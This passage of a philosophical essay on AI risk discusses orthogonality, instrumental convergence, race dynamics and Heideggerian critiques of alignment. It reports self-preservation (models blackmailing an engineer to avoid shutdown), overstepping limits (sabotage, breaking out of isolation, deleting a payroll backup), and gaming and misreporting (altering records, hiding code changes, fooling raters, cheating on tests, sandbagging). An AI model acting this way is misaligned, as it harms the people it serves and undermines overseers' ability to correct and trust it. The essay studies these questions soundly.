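They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, the kind people have, but much greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks false, because people can reflect on their goals. Someone raised to count sand might decide that counting it was pointless. The first premise looks false if both are about instrumental intelligence, because programs already play Go far better than any human and threaten nobody, since they compute only moves on the board.

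To become dangerous, a Go program would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realise this could not also think that some things matter more than Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who decides which battles matter and may lose one in order to win the war.

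That example counts against their argument, because the general gives up a battle for the sake of a war she has not questioned. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to revise their lesser goals routinely. He argues that they usually have reason to keep their final goals, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. A machine could think as broadly as the general without ever evaluating whether the war was worth winning.

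Many people who replied to an invitation on LessWrong to criticise the paper said that considering a thought is different from being moved by it. One reader, who believed in objective moral truths, granted that a machine might discover that making paperclips was wrong, but asked why the discovery would change its behaviour. Another imagined a game of Go in which everyone near the board is an unconscious simulation, and every real person will be tortured for ever unless white wins. Someone playing white could fully understand that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, and would still offer the bribe.

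Müller and Cannon had considered this reply. They allow that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but say that anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it. They say the same about relativism, the view that no goal is better than another and so there is nothing to reflect on. This demand is fair if the question is how likely a dangerous machine is. The thesis is only that high intelligence can be combined with bad goals, and a risk estimate needs much more than that.

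Müller and Cannon's charge that the argument is invalid fails, though. Skill at planning that takes in the whole world, including its people, is enough to make a machine dangerous, and it is still only skill at choosing means to an end. Broad intelligence does not settle a person's aims. One LessWrong reader gave the examples of Hitler and Andrew Wiles, the mathematician who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Reflection might not make a machine safe either. Müller and Cannon note, without advocating it, that there are arguments for human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might accept them.

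### Gandhi's pill

Nick Land, a British continental philosopher influenced by Gilles Deleuze, rejected the orthogonality thesis in blog posts. By then he had turned against democracy and called his outlook Social Darwinist. He argued that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a means, as when an animal's need for food becomes a gourmet's love of dinner. He concluded that the only real ends are those that every intelligence needs, above all the growth of intelligence. He expected a machine that pursued this end to defeat any machine whose fixed goal was making paperclips.

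Land's most interesting argument alters a thought experiment common in writing on alignment. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee what he would do. Land instead offers him a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could think through only after taking it. In Land's view, anyone who refuses this pill ranks something above thought, yet to defend the refusal by reasoning is to admit that thought is the final authority.

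Land confuses using thought with valuing it above everything else. A mother can use all her intelligence to protect her children without caring more about intelligence than about them. She may think carefully and still refuse the pill because it might make her stop loving them. LessWrong readers objected that a machine can pursue means useful to every agent whatever its final goal, and that Land never explains what would make it abandon that goal. His claim about which machines would win a competition is more serious, but the orthogonality thesis is about which machines could exist.

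Land's argument does not make AI safer, because he wanted machines to free themselves from human purposes. He described and welcomed something very similar to what Horkheimer had feared, that self-preservation would become the only aim left.

### Who chooses the ends

If intelligence does not determine a machine's aims, somebody has to choose them. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, uses Adorno and Horkheimer to criticise Bostrom's work on existential risk. He asks who would choose, though he doesn't discuss orthogonality. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested having the machine work out what people really want and having people review its answer. Højme objects that the reviewers would already need to know which values matter most. This is a real difficulty, but reviewers might recognise a terrible answer without knowing the best one.

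Højme argues more broadly that Bostrom's appeal to "Earth-originating intelligent life" repeats the pattern Adorno and Horkheimer found in the Enlightenment, in which a concept meant to free people from myth becomes a new myth. Adorno held that every concept leaves out something about the objects it covers. To find what Bostrom leaves out, Højme turns to the American philosopher Judith Butler, who asks whose deaths count as a loss. Højme imagines an asteroid six months away and a few spacecraft that can carry people to a colony. The seats would probably go to the rich and well connected, and humanity would count as having survived even though most people had died.

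That is a good criticism of maxipok, under which this could count as an OK outcome. But it gives the people without seats no reason to worry less about extinction, since they would gain most from deflecting the asteroid. Højme also says that Bostrom and Parfit consider extinction infinitely worse than the death of nearly everyone, but Parfit claimed only that the difference was very large.

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) propose machines that can judge for themselves which ends there is good reason to adopt. They begin with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives, because getting exactly what we ask for can ruin us, as it ruined King Midas. Russell wants machines that try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it, so that they have an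 incentive to ask before acting and to let people switch them off. Wright and Sparks object that people sometimes want bad things. They also deny that a machine that efficiently pursues pointless ends is really intelligent.

Bostrom could give up the word "intelligent" and still worry, since a powerful machine is dangerous whatever people call it. As a design, the proposal is compatible with his thesis, which allows for a machine that cares about good reasons as well as one that cares about paperclips. It is also close to what Horkheimer found missing from modern reason. But it would make the machine harder to control. Russell's machine defers to people because they are the best source of information about what they want. A machine that tries to work out what is good would defer only while it judged people better at this than itself. Wright and Sparks expect a machine that responds to reasons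 to be uncertain about its ends, as Russell's is, but that uncertainty need not lead it to consult its makers.

### Competent fanatics

Fanatics are perhaps the nearest human equivalent of the paperclip machine, since they can plan well for an aim they no longer examine. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. It gives particular attention to the things fanatics want for their own sake, which may matter most as superintelligent AI approaches.

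An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology replied that the Frankfurt School had already found a danger in reason itself, once it is reduced to calculation and control. The student also mentioned the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged while presenting itself as a champion of freedom. Althaus, who co-wrote the essay, answered that the Nazis had rejected the Enlightenment from the start and replaced evidence with blood, soil and the leader's intuition. He thought Horkheimer and Adorno had confused running trains efficiently with a commitment to reason as a guide to truth. He blamed fanatical anti-communism for the American role in Indonesia.

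The student replied that Horkheimer and Adorno had never called the Nazis faithful heirs of the Enlightenment. They had warned that a modern society can keep its technical reason and lose the ability to criticise its aims. Althaus agreed that this happens, but only, he thought, when people abandon Enlightenment values, so the remedy is more reason.

Althaus is right about Nazi doctrine, but the student describes the book more accurately. They agree that technical skill can outlast moral reflection, which is roughly the orthogonality thesis applied to societies. Much of their remaining disagreement is over the word "reason". Althaus wants more of it, but he includes humility and a willingness to revise beliefs in the term, and he ties it to universal rights. Nobody acquires all that just by getting better at prediction and planning, and a fanatic who got better at them would be more dangerous.

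### Training on reasons

Researchers can use language models to study how an artificial system acquires its aims. In earlier tests, Anthropic had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated which kinds of training would stop this. They used three tests that tempted a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. The team then trained versions of it on different texts.

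| Training text | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of examples with about one twenty-eighth of the text, although a person, not the AI, faced the temptation in the advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and misbehaviour was 19% when the team left out that step. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

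People at Anthropic chose the reasons, and training adjusted the network until it produced similar ones, so the result does not show that the model was argued into better aims. The team suspects that the bad behaviour also came from training, because the training data included many stories about AIs that turn on people. The model behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Greater ability did not guarantee better behaviour, since Claude Opus 4, the larger model of the same generation, was more prone to this misconduct than Sonnet 4.

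The results still offer Müller and Cannon some encouragement. Explanations improved behaviour more than examples did, which suggests that these systems' grasp of reasons is connected to their tendency to act on them. But the connection is unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such training can make bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. Anthropic has since found agents altering records and hiding code changes in simulated deployments.

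This evidence bears more on two claims about engineering than on the orthogonality thesis, which covers all possible minds and so can't be proved or refuted this way. Armstrong argued that people who can build a human-level AI can build it with any goal, but Anthropic's researchers have trouble giving their models even the aims they have chosen. Bostrom expected simple goals to be easier to build than human-like ones, whereas developers of language models began with human writing and got systems that imitate many kinds of character, good and bad. A better test of the thesis would train models towards different aims, make them more capable, and check whether reflection brought their aims together. If their aims converged regardless of training, Müller and Cannon would have the evidence that their argument lacks.

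## 2014–2026: Autonomous technique, instrumental convergence and competition

Writers on AI risk have two arguments for expecting trouble even when people mean well and the machines have harmless goals. One is that a capable machine would seek power and resources as means to almost any goal. The other is that competing firms and states will adopt whatever gives them an advantage, whether or not they like the result. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. Readers often merge the two arguments, however, and both resemble Ellul's thesis that technique develops by its own rules and people no longer choose its course.

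### From Bordeaux to Silicon Valley

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) collected the many versions of the fear that technology is out of human control. He found it in the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and Heidegger, and wrote that his own use of the idea came most directly from Ellul. Winner taught at MIT, and Weizenbaum was among the colleagues who commented on his drafts.

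Winner admitted that the idea looked "patently bizarre", and he knew that it could serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had partly blamed runaway technology for the Nazi regime's crimes. Winner also quoted Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, who objected that "Men may be captives, but only of other men." One of Winner's own examples supports Melman, because it traces the loss of control to rivalry between nations. Heisenberg wrote that technical civilisation had gone beyond human control because nations with strong science had become powerful, so nations without that tradition had to take it up as well.

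Ellul's most notorious reader was Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose homemade bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. His manifesto, which The Washington Post printed in 1995, repeats Ellul's claim that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Ellul, who died in 1994, had written a book telling Christians to reject violence.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, came across a passage from the manifesto in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It describes people handing more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society is too complex for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy saw some merit in this, although one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of his. He quoted the passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a Wired essay in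 which he proposed giving up research on AI.

Kevin Kelly, Wired's founding executive editor, drew the opposite conclusion in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He called the worldwide network of machines and systems the "technium" and described it as a seventh kingdom of nature. He devoted a chapter to Kaczynski and agreed with him that technology forms a self-sustaining whole, but thought people should welcome it because it gives them more choices.

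Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, calls the technium an "uncredited repackaging" of Ellul's technique. He argues that substantivism began as a warning about modern technology and that Silicon Valley writers turned it into a celebration. To do so, they had to abandon Ellul's opposition between technique and nature. Kurzweil and Kelly instead present technology as the next stage of natural evolution, which makes resistance look futile. Ellul also expected technique to crush capitalism in the end, whereas Kurzweil's version helps to justify free markets.

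Vaccari thinks this story suits technology companies because the public hears that acceleration happens by itself, although a few powerful people direct it. Meanwhile, advertisers still tell each customer that a device is a neutral tool for her own purposes. He also suspects that the prediction is self-fulfilling, because people who believe it build and fund what it predicts. His account fits Kurzweil and Kelly well. It fits Yudkowsky and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* less well, because both shared the forecast of an intelligence explosion but still warned of its dangers.

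### One machine's plan

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to switch it off unless its designers took special care, because a robot that is off wins no games. Bostrom developed the point in 2012. He listed five things that agents with very different final goals would seek: their own survival, the preservation of their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The reasoning behind instrumental convergence runs:

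1. An agent has a final goal that depends on how the world turns out.
2. It predicts what would follow from each available action and takes the one that best serves the goal.
3. With most such goals, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more knowledge and materials.
4. So with most goals it has a reason to secure these things, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake.
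5. People can switch it off, change its goal or use the same materials for something else.
6. So an agent able to overcome people has a reason to do it, unless its goal includes leaving them in charge or the attempt would cost more than it gains.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep a seed bank cold for a century. The grid may fail, and a future director may sell the building. Spare generators, legal control of the site and a copy of the machine in another country would all make success more likely, so the machine has a reason to seek them even though control is not its goal. The argument doesn't depend on competition and would apply even if only one such machine existed.

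Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the third step a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In the simplest case, an agent can either be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the probability that the agent's favourite is one of those three is 3/4. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open, the probability is 99/100. Under most possible goals, the agent therefore does better by staying on, because that keeps more options open.

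But engineers don't choose goals at random, and they can try to train a machine to prefer being switched off whenever its operators ask. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also found, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), that random goals support only part of Bostrom's list. An agent with random goals would tend to keep its goals, leave less to chance and give itself more choices later, but he found no such tendency towards the other items. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

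### What a bed requires

Willem Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, thinks researchers have catalogued instrumental goals without asking what kind of thing they are. Like Heidegger, he goes back to Aristotle's account of making, but he wants to advise people who govern AI, not question their whole way of seeing the world.

Aristotle distinguished natural things from artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces by nature, while a bed is for sleeping only because people made it for that. To serve that purpose, the bed has to be stable and roughly level, although nothing in the nature of wood requires it. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, meaning what must be so for some end to be achieved. Fourie applies the idea to AI systems, whose ends come from developers and users. If developers reward long-term planning and then run the system where resources are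 scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary to the end they set, even though nobody asked the system to do this.

Other behaviour of this kind may arise by accident. In Fourie's version of an example from Aristotle, a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. Each went for his own reasons, not to meet the other. In the same way, training data, a user's request and some feature of the network may combine to produce behaviour that no designer intended. Fourie concludes that engineers cannot simply remove either kind of behaviour as they would a bug. He advises them to limit what a system can do and perhaps how far ahead it plans.

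The comparison with a bed makes the necessity look stricter than it is. Nobody can sleep on a bed that slopes like a roof, but the seed bank could stay cold without its controller taking over the site. Taking over would merely make that more likely. Fourie's own remedy also suggests that engineers can remove some of these goals, since a machine that plans only for the next hour has little reason to keep itself running until next year. Such a machine would also be less useful, and a company whose competitors sell machines that plan months ahead might be unwilling to accept that limit.

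### The fish farms

In a hypothetical lake, 1,000 fish farms would each earn $1,000 a month without pollution. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But if one farmer turns off his filter, he earns $999 and the others earn $699 each. The other farmers have the same reason to turn off theirs, and if they all do, the lake is as dirty as before.

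Scott Alexander used this example in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He argued that when people compete hard enough, those who sacrifice some other value for an advantage do better, and the rest must copy them or drop out. All the farmers can see that a clean lake would be better, but none of them can achieve it alone. Alexander took Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Winner had also quoted Ginsberg, on being caught in a "giant machine". Alexander hoped for a superintelligence with human values, strong enough to end such competition. People would have to solve the alignment problem first, probably while competing with one another. Ellul would have regarded rule by such a machine as the completion of the process he feared.

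Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, put the argument in evolutionary terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread. Companies will try many AI systems, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that do best. If a system that bends rules or makes itself hard to replace earns its company more, such systems will become common even if no one wanted them.

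*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a risk that doesn't depend on machines seeking power. It argues that states and economies have served people partly because governments needed citizens for taxes and soldiers, and companies needed workers. If AI systems do the work, those in charge have less reason to take account of everyone else. Each replacement makes sense to whoever orders it, because an organisation that keeps slower and more expensive human staff falls behind. People could lose nearly all influence without any machine rebelling, much as in the passage Joy quoted.

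Citizens could vote for limits while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues reply that states face the same pressure as companies, and that firms with great wealth and few employees can influence a state's laws. How fast voters would lose influence is the least certain part of their argument. If it took decades, voters would have many chances to object.

### Sorting Ellul's characteristics

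Ellul listed six characteristics of modern technique. The table shows which AI argument, if either, each one resembles.

| Ellul's characteristic | Nearest AI argument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatism | Competitive pressure | Whoever declines the more efficient method loses ground |
| Self-augmentation | Neither | Inventions can build on one another without rivals or a planning machine |
| Monism | Neither | It concerns whether people can separate good uses from bad ones |
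| Linking of techniques | Instrumental convergence, in part | An end makes further means necessary, but no single agent plans them |
| Universality | Competitive pressure | States copy their rivals' methods in order to keep up |
| Autonomy | Competitive pressure, in part | Rivals can end up where none of them wanted to go, but Ellul also thought technique set its own moral standard |

Competition explains more of Ellul's list than instrumental convergence does, because instrumental convergence applies to agents with goals, and technique as he describes it is not an agent. Competition also provides a mechanism for automatism, which Ellul had defended with a poor comparison to arithmetic. For example, a manager may be free to choose between two methods but still expect to lose her job if she picks the slower one.

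The match is imperfect because competitors need to win, and the most efficient product does not always sell best. Simondon, whom Vaccari uses against the singularity writers, thought markets often hold technology back by adding superfluous features. The tail fins on American cars of the 1950s, for example, won customers without making the cars drive any better.

Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, uses Ellul to argue that Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety look for the danger in the wrong place. They expect a particular machine to go wrong in the future, so they discuss confining it or giving it better values. Heystee thinks technology is already out of control, meaning that it works against human purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. Society as a whole is organised for efficiency, so there is nothing to switch off. Heystee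 declines to call this technology "rogue" because schools and employers train people to want what it can provide, so it doesn't oppose them.

Heystee accepts that a rogue superintelligence might also threaten humanity, so the two warnings are compatible. The charge that the Center for AI Safety has missed the social danger is harder to defend. As Heystee notes, the center itself expects the pursuit of efficiency to guide AI development even at the expense of safety, which is much the same danger. Heystee also needs a way to tell which purposes are really people's own, because someone who wants cheap food and a quick diagnosis may want efficiency for good reasons.

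### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories are racing for a market worth $12 billion. If they work at the same speed, each can expect half of it. If only one skips its safety tests, it wins the whole market. But each laboratory that skips its tests adds a one in ten chance of an accident that would cost each of them $40 billion, an expected loss of $4 billion each. The table gives their expected gains in billions of dollars.

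| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 6, B 6 | A −4, B 8 |
| **A hurries** | A 8, B −4 | A −2, B −2 |

If B is careful, A gains $8 billion by hurrying and $6 billion by taking care. If B hurries, A loses $2 billion by hurrying and $4 billion by taking care. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and lose $2 billion each, although they would have gained $6 billion each if both had taken care. This can happen even if their directors are decent people who fully understand the danger.

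Now suppose that both laboratories sign an agreement, enforceable in court, to pay $5 billion if they hurry. If B is careful, A now gains $3 billion by hurrying and $6 billion by taking care. If B hurries, A loses $7 billion by hurrying and $4 billion by taking care. Each laboratory does better by being careful whatever the other does, so both are careful. They still want what they wanted before, but hurrying now pays less. Because hurrying was worth an extra $2 billion, a $5 billion penalty deters it if inspectors catch more than 40% of offenders.

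Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

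If one of two teams is ahead by *d* and both know it, the team behind can overtake only by cutting its safety below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff from trying is therefore at most *s* − *d*, while its expected payoff from staying behind is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will hold back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which is true when *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.2, which leaves an 80% probability of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.4, that level rises to 0.5. If the enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

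In the model, a team that shares in its rival's success has less reason to take risks, which suggests that an agreement to share the benefits of AI could help even without inspectors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger can grow with the number of teams. To their surprise, it can grow too when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because teams that know they are level have the most to gain from taking fewer safety precautions.

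### Why Ellul would doubt the agreement

In the example of the two laboratories, a laboratory that hurries gains half the market minus $4 billion. If the market grows from $12 billion to $30 billion, that gain rises from $2 billion to $11 billion, and the $5 billion penalty no longer deters either laboratory. Ellul thought that each technique makes others possible, so he would expect the gain from hurrying to keep growing. Governments would have to keep raising the penalty, although they also want the tax revenue and the weapons. Governments also compete with one another, so they face the same problem they are supposed to solve for the laboratories.

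An effective treaty would also need inspectors to track computer chip sales and monitor activity inside data centres. Ellul could compare them to the police he describes, who must watch everyone to be sure of catching criminals, and could call a successful treaty a further advance of technique. But if a treaty's success and failure would both confirm his thesis, governments can't use it to decide whether to sign.

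States have tried such treaties. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Game theory can explain both results, because states had little to gain from cheating on the first treaty and little risk of being caught cheating on the second.

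Heystee predicted that the forces behind AI development would ignore calls for a pause. In March 2023, thousands of people, including several prominent AI researchers, had signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory stopped. This fits Ellul's view, but it also fits the game theorists' payoff table, since the letter carried no penalty. The evidence would favour Ellul over the game theorists only if a treaty with strong penalties and good inspectors failed.

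Heystee also follows Ellul in claiming that nobody could have had nuclear power without first developing the bomb. Enrico Fermi's team started a reactor in Chicago in December 1942 as part of the bomb project, more than two years before the first bomb test. The two technologies were therefore connected, but Canada and Japan later built nuclear power stations without building bombs.

### Efficient at what?

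The philosopher David Roden, in *In and Out of Control*, accepts Ellul's account of how technique grows but not his account of what it is. Roden prefers Ellul to Heidegger as a starting point because Ellul's explanation is naturalistic, referring to ordinary social conditions, while Heidegger's refers to the way being discloses itself.

Roden divides Ellul's theory into a claim that the essence of technique is efficiency and an account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous, and he argues that the two conflict. Technique can grow by itself only if people can reuse a method from one setting in another. A spreadsheet, for example, can help a charity plan famine relief or a loan shark track his victims. It is efficient for both, but nothing about it determines which of them should use it.

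Roden supports this with Derrida's idea that words and other signs work only because people can repeat them in contexts their authors never foresaw. Roden similarly argues that specific mechanisms copy techniques, which can support different ways of life in different places. The process may therefore be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, much as Ellul said, without prescribing any particular values.

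This makes Ellul's thesis more believable, because hospitals and orchestras that use modern methods for their own purposes no longer count against it. It also brings him closer to the orthogonality thesis, since a method's power to spread doesn't determine what people or machines will use it for. But this offers only limited comfort, because a process that nobody controls can do great harm without favouring any values.

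### Agents that copy one another

The two AI arguments can be hard to tell apart in a particular case. Suppose a developer tests a group of AI agents on hacking tasks and intends to keep them isolated. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and many of them help break into another company's computers to learn how the test is scored.

This would look like instrumental convergence on a small scale, because information and access are useful for almost any task. Competition among the agents wouldn't explain it, since they would be helping one another. But the break-in alone would not show that each agent had inferred from its goal that it needed access. If training had rewarded earlier models for finding out how tests were scored, the agents might only be following a habit. Part of it would also fit Fourie's category of accident, because the agents would be communicating in a way the test's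 designers had not intended.

Now suppose that one agent cheats on its task, and that others who see it begin to cheat too.

On the fish farms, too, one farmer turns off his filter and the others follow, but they do so because it is profitable, so a fine would stop them. The agents might instead take the example as a sign of what agents in their position do, or simply continue a pattern. An experimenter could test this by showing some agents a cheat that succeeds and others a cheat that is caught and rejected. If both groups then cheated equally often, the reward for cheating would not explain their behavior.

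Such a result would be hard to reconcile with Ellul's view that methods spread because they are efficient, since the method would be spreading even after it had failed. Roden's version would fit the result better, because it requires only that agents can copy a method and repeat it in a new setting. Engineers would have to conclude that penalties were not enough and that they also needed to control which agents could see one another's work.

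### Giving up an advantage

Ellul's claim about automatism implies that nobody who has found a more effective method will choose a less effective one. Austria's voters made a choice like that when they refused to switch on a finished nuclear power station, but they were not competing for customers. A company that made such a choice would be a better test. For example, an AI company might remove material about cyberattacks from its model's training data to limit misuse, and the model might then score 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%.

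The company would be giving up something commercially valuable, because skill at hacking overlaps with skills customers pay for, such as finding faults in software. If Ellul's claim allows no exceptions, one such decision would refute it.

But the size of the sacrifice matters. If the company's previous model had scored 30%, it would have given up 10 of a possible 60 points of improvement, or a sixth, and the new model would still be far better at hacking than the old one. If the company also let anyone download the model, other people could try to train the missing skill back in.

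Game theorists could easily explain such a decision, since a company can be careful when it gives up little by doing so. A harder test would be a laboratory that gave up something large, such as months of work on its best model, while its rivals carried on. Other laboratories would learn not to follow it if it lost its customers and staff, but if it kept them, the pressure would turn out to be weaker than Ellul's account and the race models imply.

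## 2016–2026: AI risk as an engineering problem, and the Heideggerian objection

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about machines that nobody could yet build, so nobody could test remedies on them. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with machines that existed or soon would. They set superintelligence aside and wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended harm resulting from poor design.

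"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used a robot that cleans an office as its main example. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its cameras. It has to learn that a sweet wrapper is rubbish and a dropped phone is not, without asking someone every time. It should try out new ways of mopping but never push a wet mop into an electric socket, and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory. Amodei and his colleagues gave each problem a technical name and suggested experiments, so a doctoral student could work on one without having an opinion about the fate of humanity.

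An engineer who works this way assumes that someone can specify a target, that tests can measure how far the machine falls short of it, and that some method will correct the shortfall. Suppose the target is a clean floor with nothing broken, and a cleaning robot breaks a vase in seven of every 100 runs. The engineer adds a penalty for moving anything that isn't dirt, and breakages fall to one in every 100 runs. The team then goes on to the next fault. Engineers made airliners safe in much the same way, by measuring faults and fixing them one after another.

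### Ratings, principles and tests

Many targets are hard to specify. Most people can recognise a good backflip, for example, but nobody has a formula for one. In 2017 Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A separate network learned to score the clips in a way that predicted people's choices. Under the standard formula for such scores, people should prefer a clip that scores one point higher than the other about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88% of the time. The robot then practised whatever raised its score. It learned to flip from about 900 comparisons, which took a rater less than an hour.

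In another task, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the training target was raters' approval. The hand learned to get that approval by hovering between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping.

OpenAI later used ratings to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. In 2022 Anthropic replaced some of the raters with a list of written principles, which it called a constitution. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, and a model also judged which of two answers followed them better.

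Developers also test their models before release. Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment in 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments of weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Google also looked for cheating and overreach, and for signs that the model recognised a test and did badly on purpose, which would make the results unreliable.

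### The care home

Suppose a care home gives each resident an AI companion, and engineers train it on how content the residents say they are each evening. The residents come to prefer the companion to their children, because the children arrive late and argue about the will. The children see that their parents are happy and visit less, and the scores keep rising.

An engineer who thinks something has gone wrong can add family visits to the target. The companion will then arrange visits of whatever length and frequency raises the total most. A follower of Heidegger would think this makes matters worse, because a daughter's visit has become one more supply to schedule. Put as an argument, the objection runs:

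1. To align a system, engineers have to turn what people value into something that training can raise or lower, such as a rating.
2. Training trades these quantities off against one another, so it treats all values as comparable, including those that are not.
3. Values that people handle in this way appear to them as stock to order and use, which is enframing.
4. The danger of enframing is that people forget that things can appear in any other way.
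5. When a system fails, people may notice what its designers left out. When it succeeds, they have less occasion to notice.
6. So a perfectly aligned system could complete the danger instead of removing it.

In *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), Heman Shakeri, who works in data science at the University of Virginia, argues for the first three steps. He accepts that modern AI does what its builders say it does. But he holds that values have no common measure, so making them targets "transforms them into resources to be maximized". One of his examples is fairness, which engineers often treat as a limit on how differently a system may treat two groups. If a bank requires its model to keep two groups' loan approval rates within two percentage points of each other, it can calculate how much accuracy the model loses for each point by which the gap narrows. Shakeri doesn't call such methods wrong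 and thinks they matter in practice, but he argues that greater sophistication "merely perfects the enframing".

He is more critical of human ratings. A model trained on them learns to check its answers against the average opinion of anonymous raters rather than the truth, which reminds him of what Heidegger called *das Man*, the "they" whose opinions people repeat without making them their own.

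Shakeri also gives a mathematical example in which half of a group scores 0 on some trait and half scores 10. A system trained to minimise squared error will predict 5 for everybody, although nobody scored 5, because that gives an error of 25 each time, while predicting 0 gives an average error of 50. This is a good warning about averages, but Shakeri grants that engineers have methods that keep the two halves separate, so the example counts only against this formula, not formulas in general.

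The third step of the argument needs more support than he gives it. A nurse who follows a sick child's temperature on a chart all night doesn't come to see the child as a number. A Heideggerian has to add that when whole institutions are managed by measurement, people gradually lose other ways of seeing. Schools that teach to the test give that claim some support, but testing it would require studying how institutions actually change the people in them.

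### A hammer that works overnight

Shakeri concludes that the alignment problem is a pseudo-problem, which dissolves once people stop regarding AI as a defective mind and treat it as equipment, like the carpenter's hammer in *Being and Time*. In his view, engineers no more need to make AI care about human values than they need to make a calculator care about them. They only have to calibrate it to serve the particular person who answers for its use. A chatbot's false statement is then a malfunction, not a lie, and the person, who can suffer from a mistake, makes every morally serious or irreversible decision.

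Shakeri's advice to calibrate AI is sensible for a program that answers one question and stops, but AI agents now work for hours on a single instruction. Suppose a manager tells an agent at six in the evening to cut the company's computing bill by a fifth, then goes home. By morning it has taken 2,000 steps, one of which deleted the only backup of the payroll. Unlike a hammer, which stops when the carpenter lets go, the agent kept making choices after she left, and how well it chose depended on how well its training had fitted it to what she would have wanted. To calibrate it to serve her reliably, engineers would have to make it pursue what she intends. That is the definition of alignment, so Shakeri has renamed the problem.

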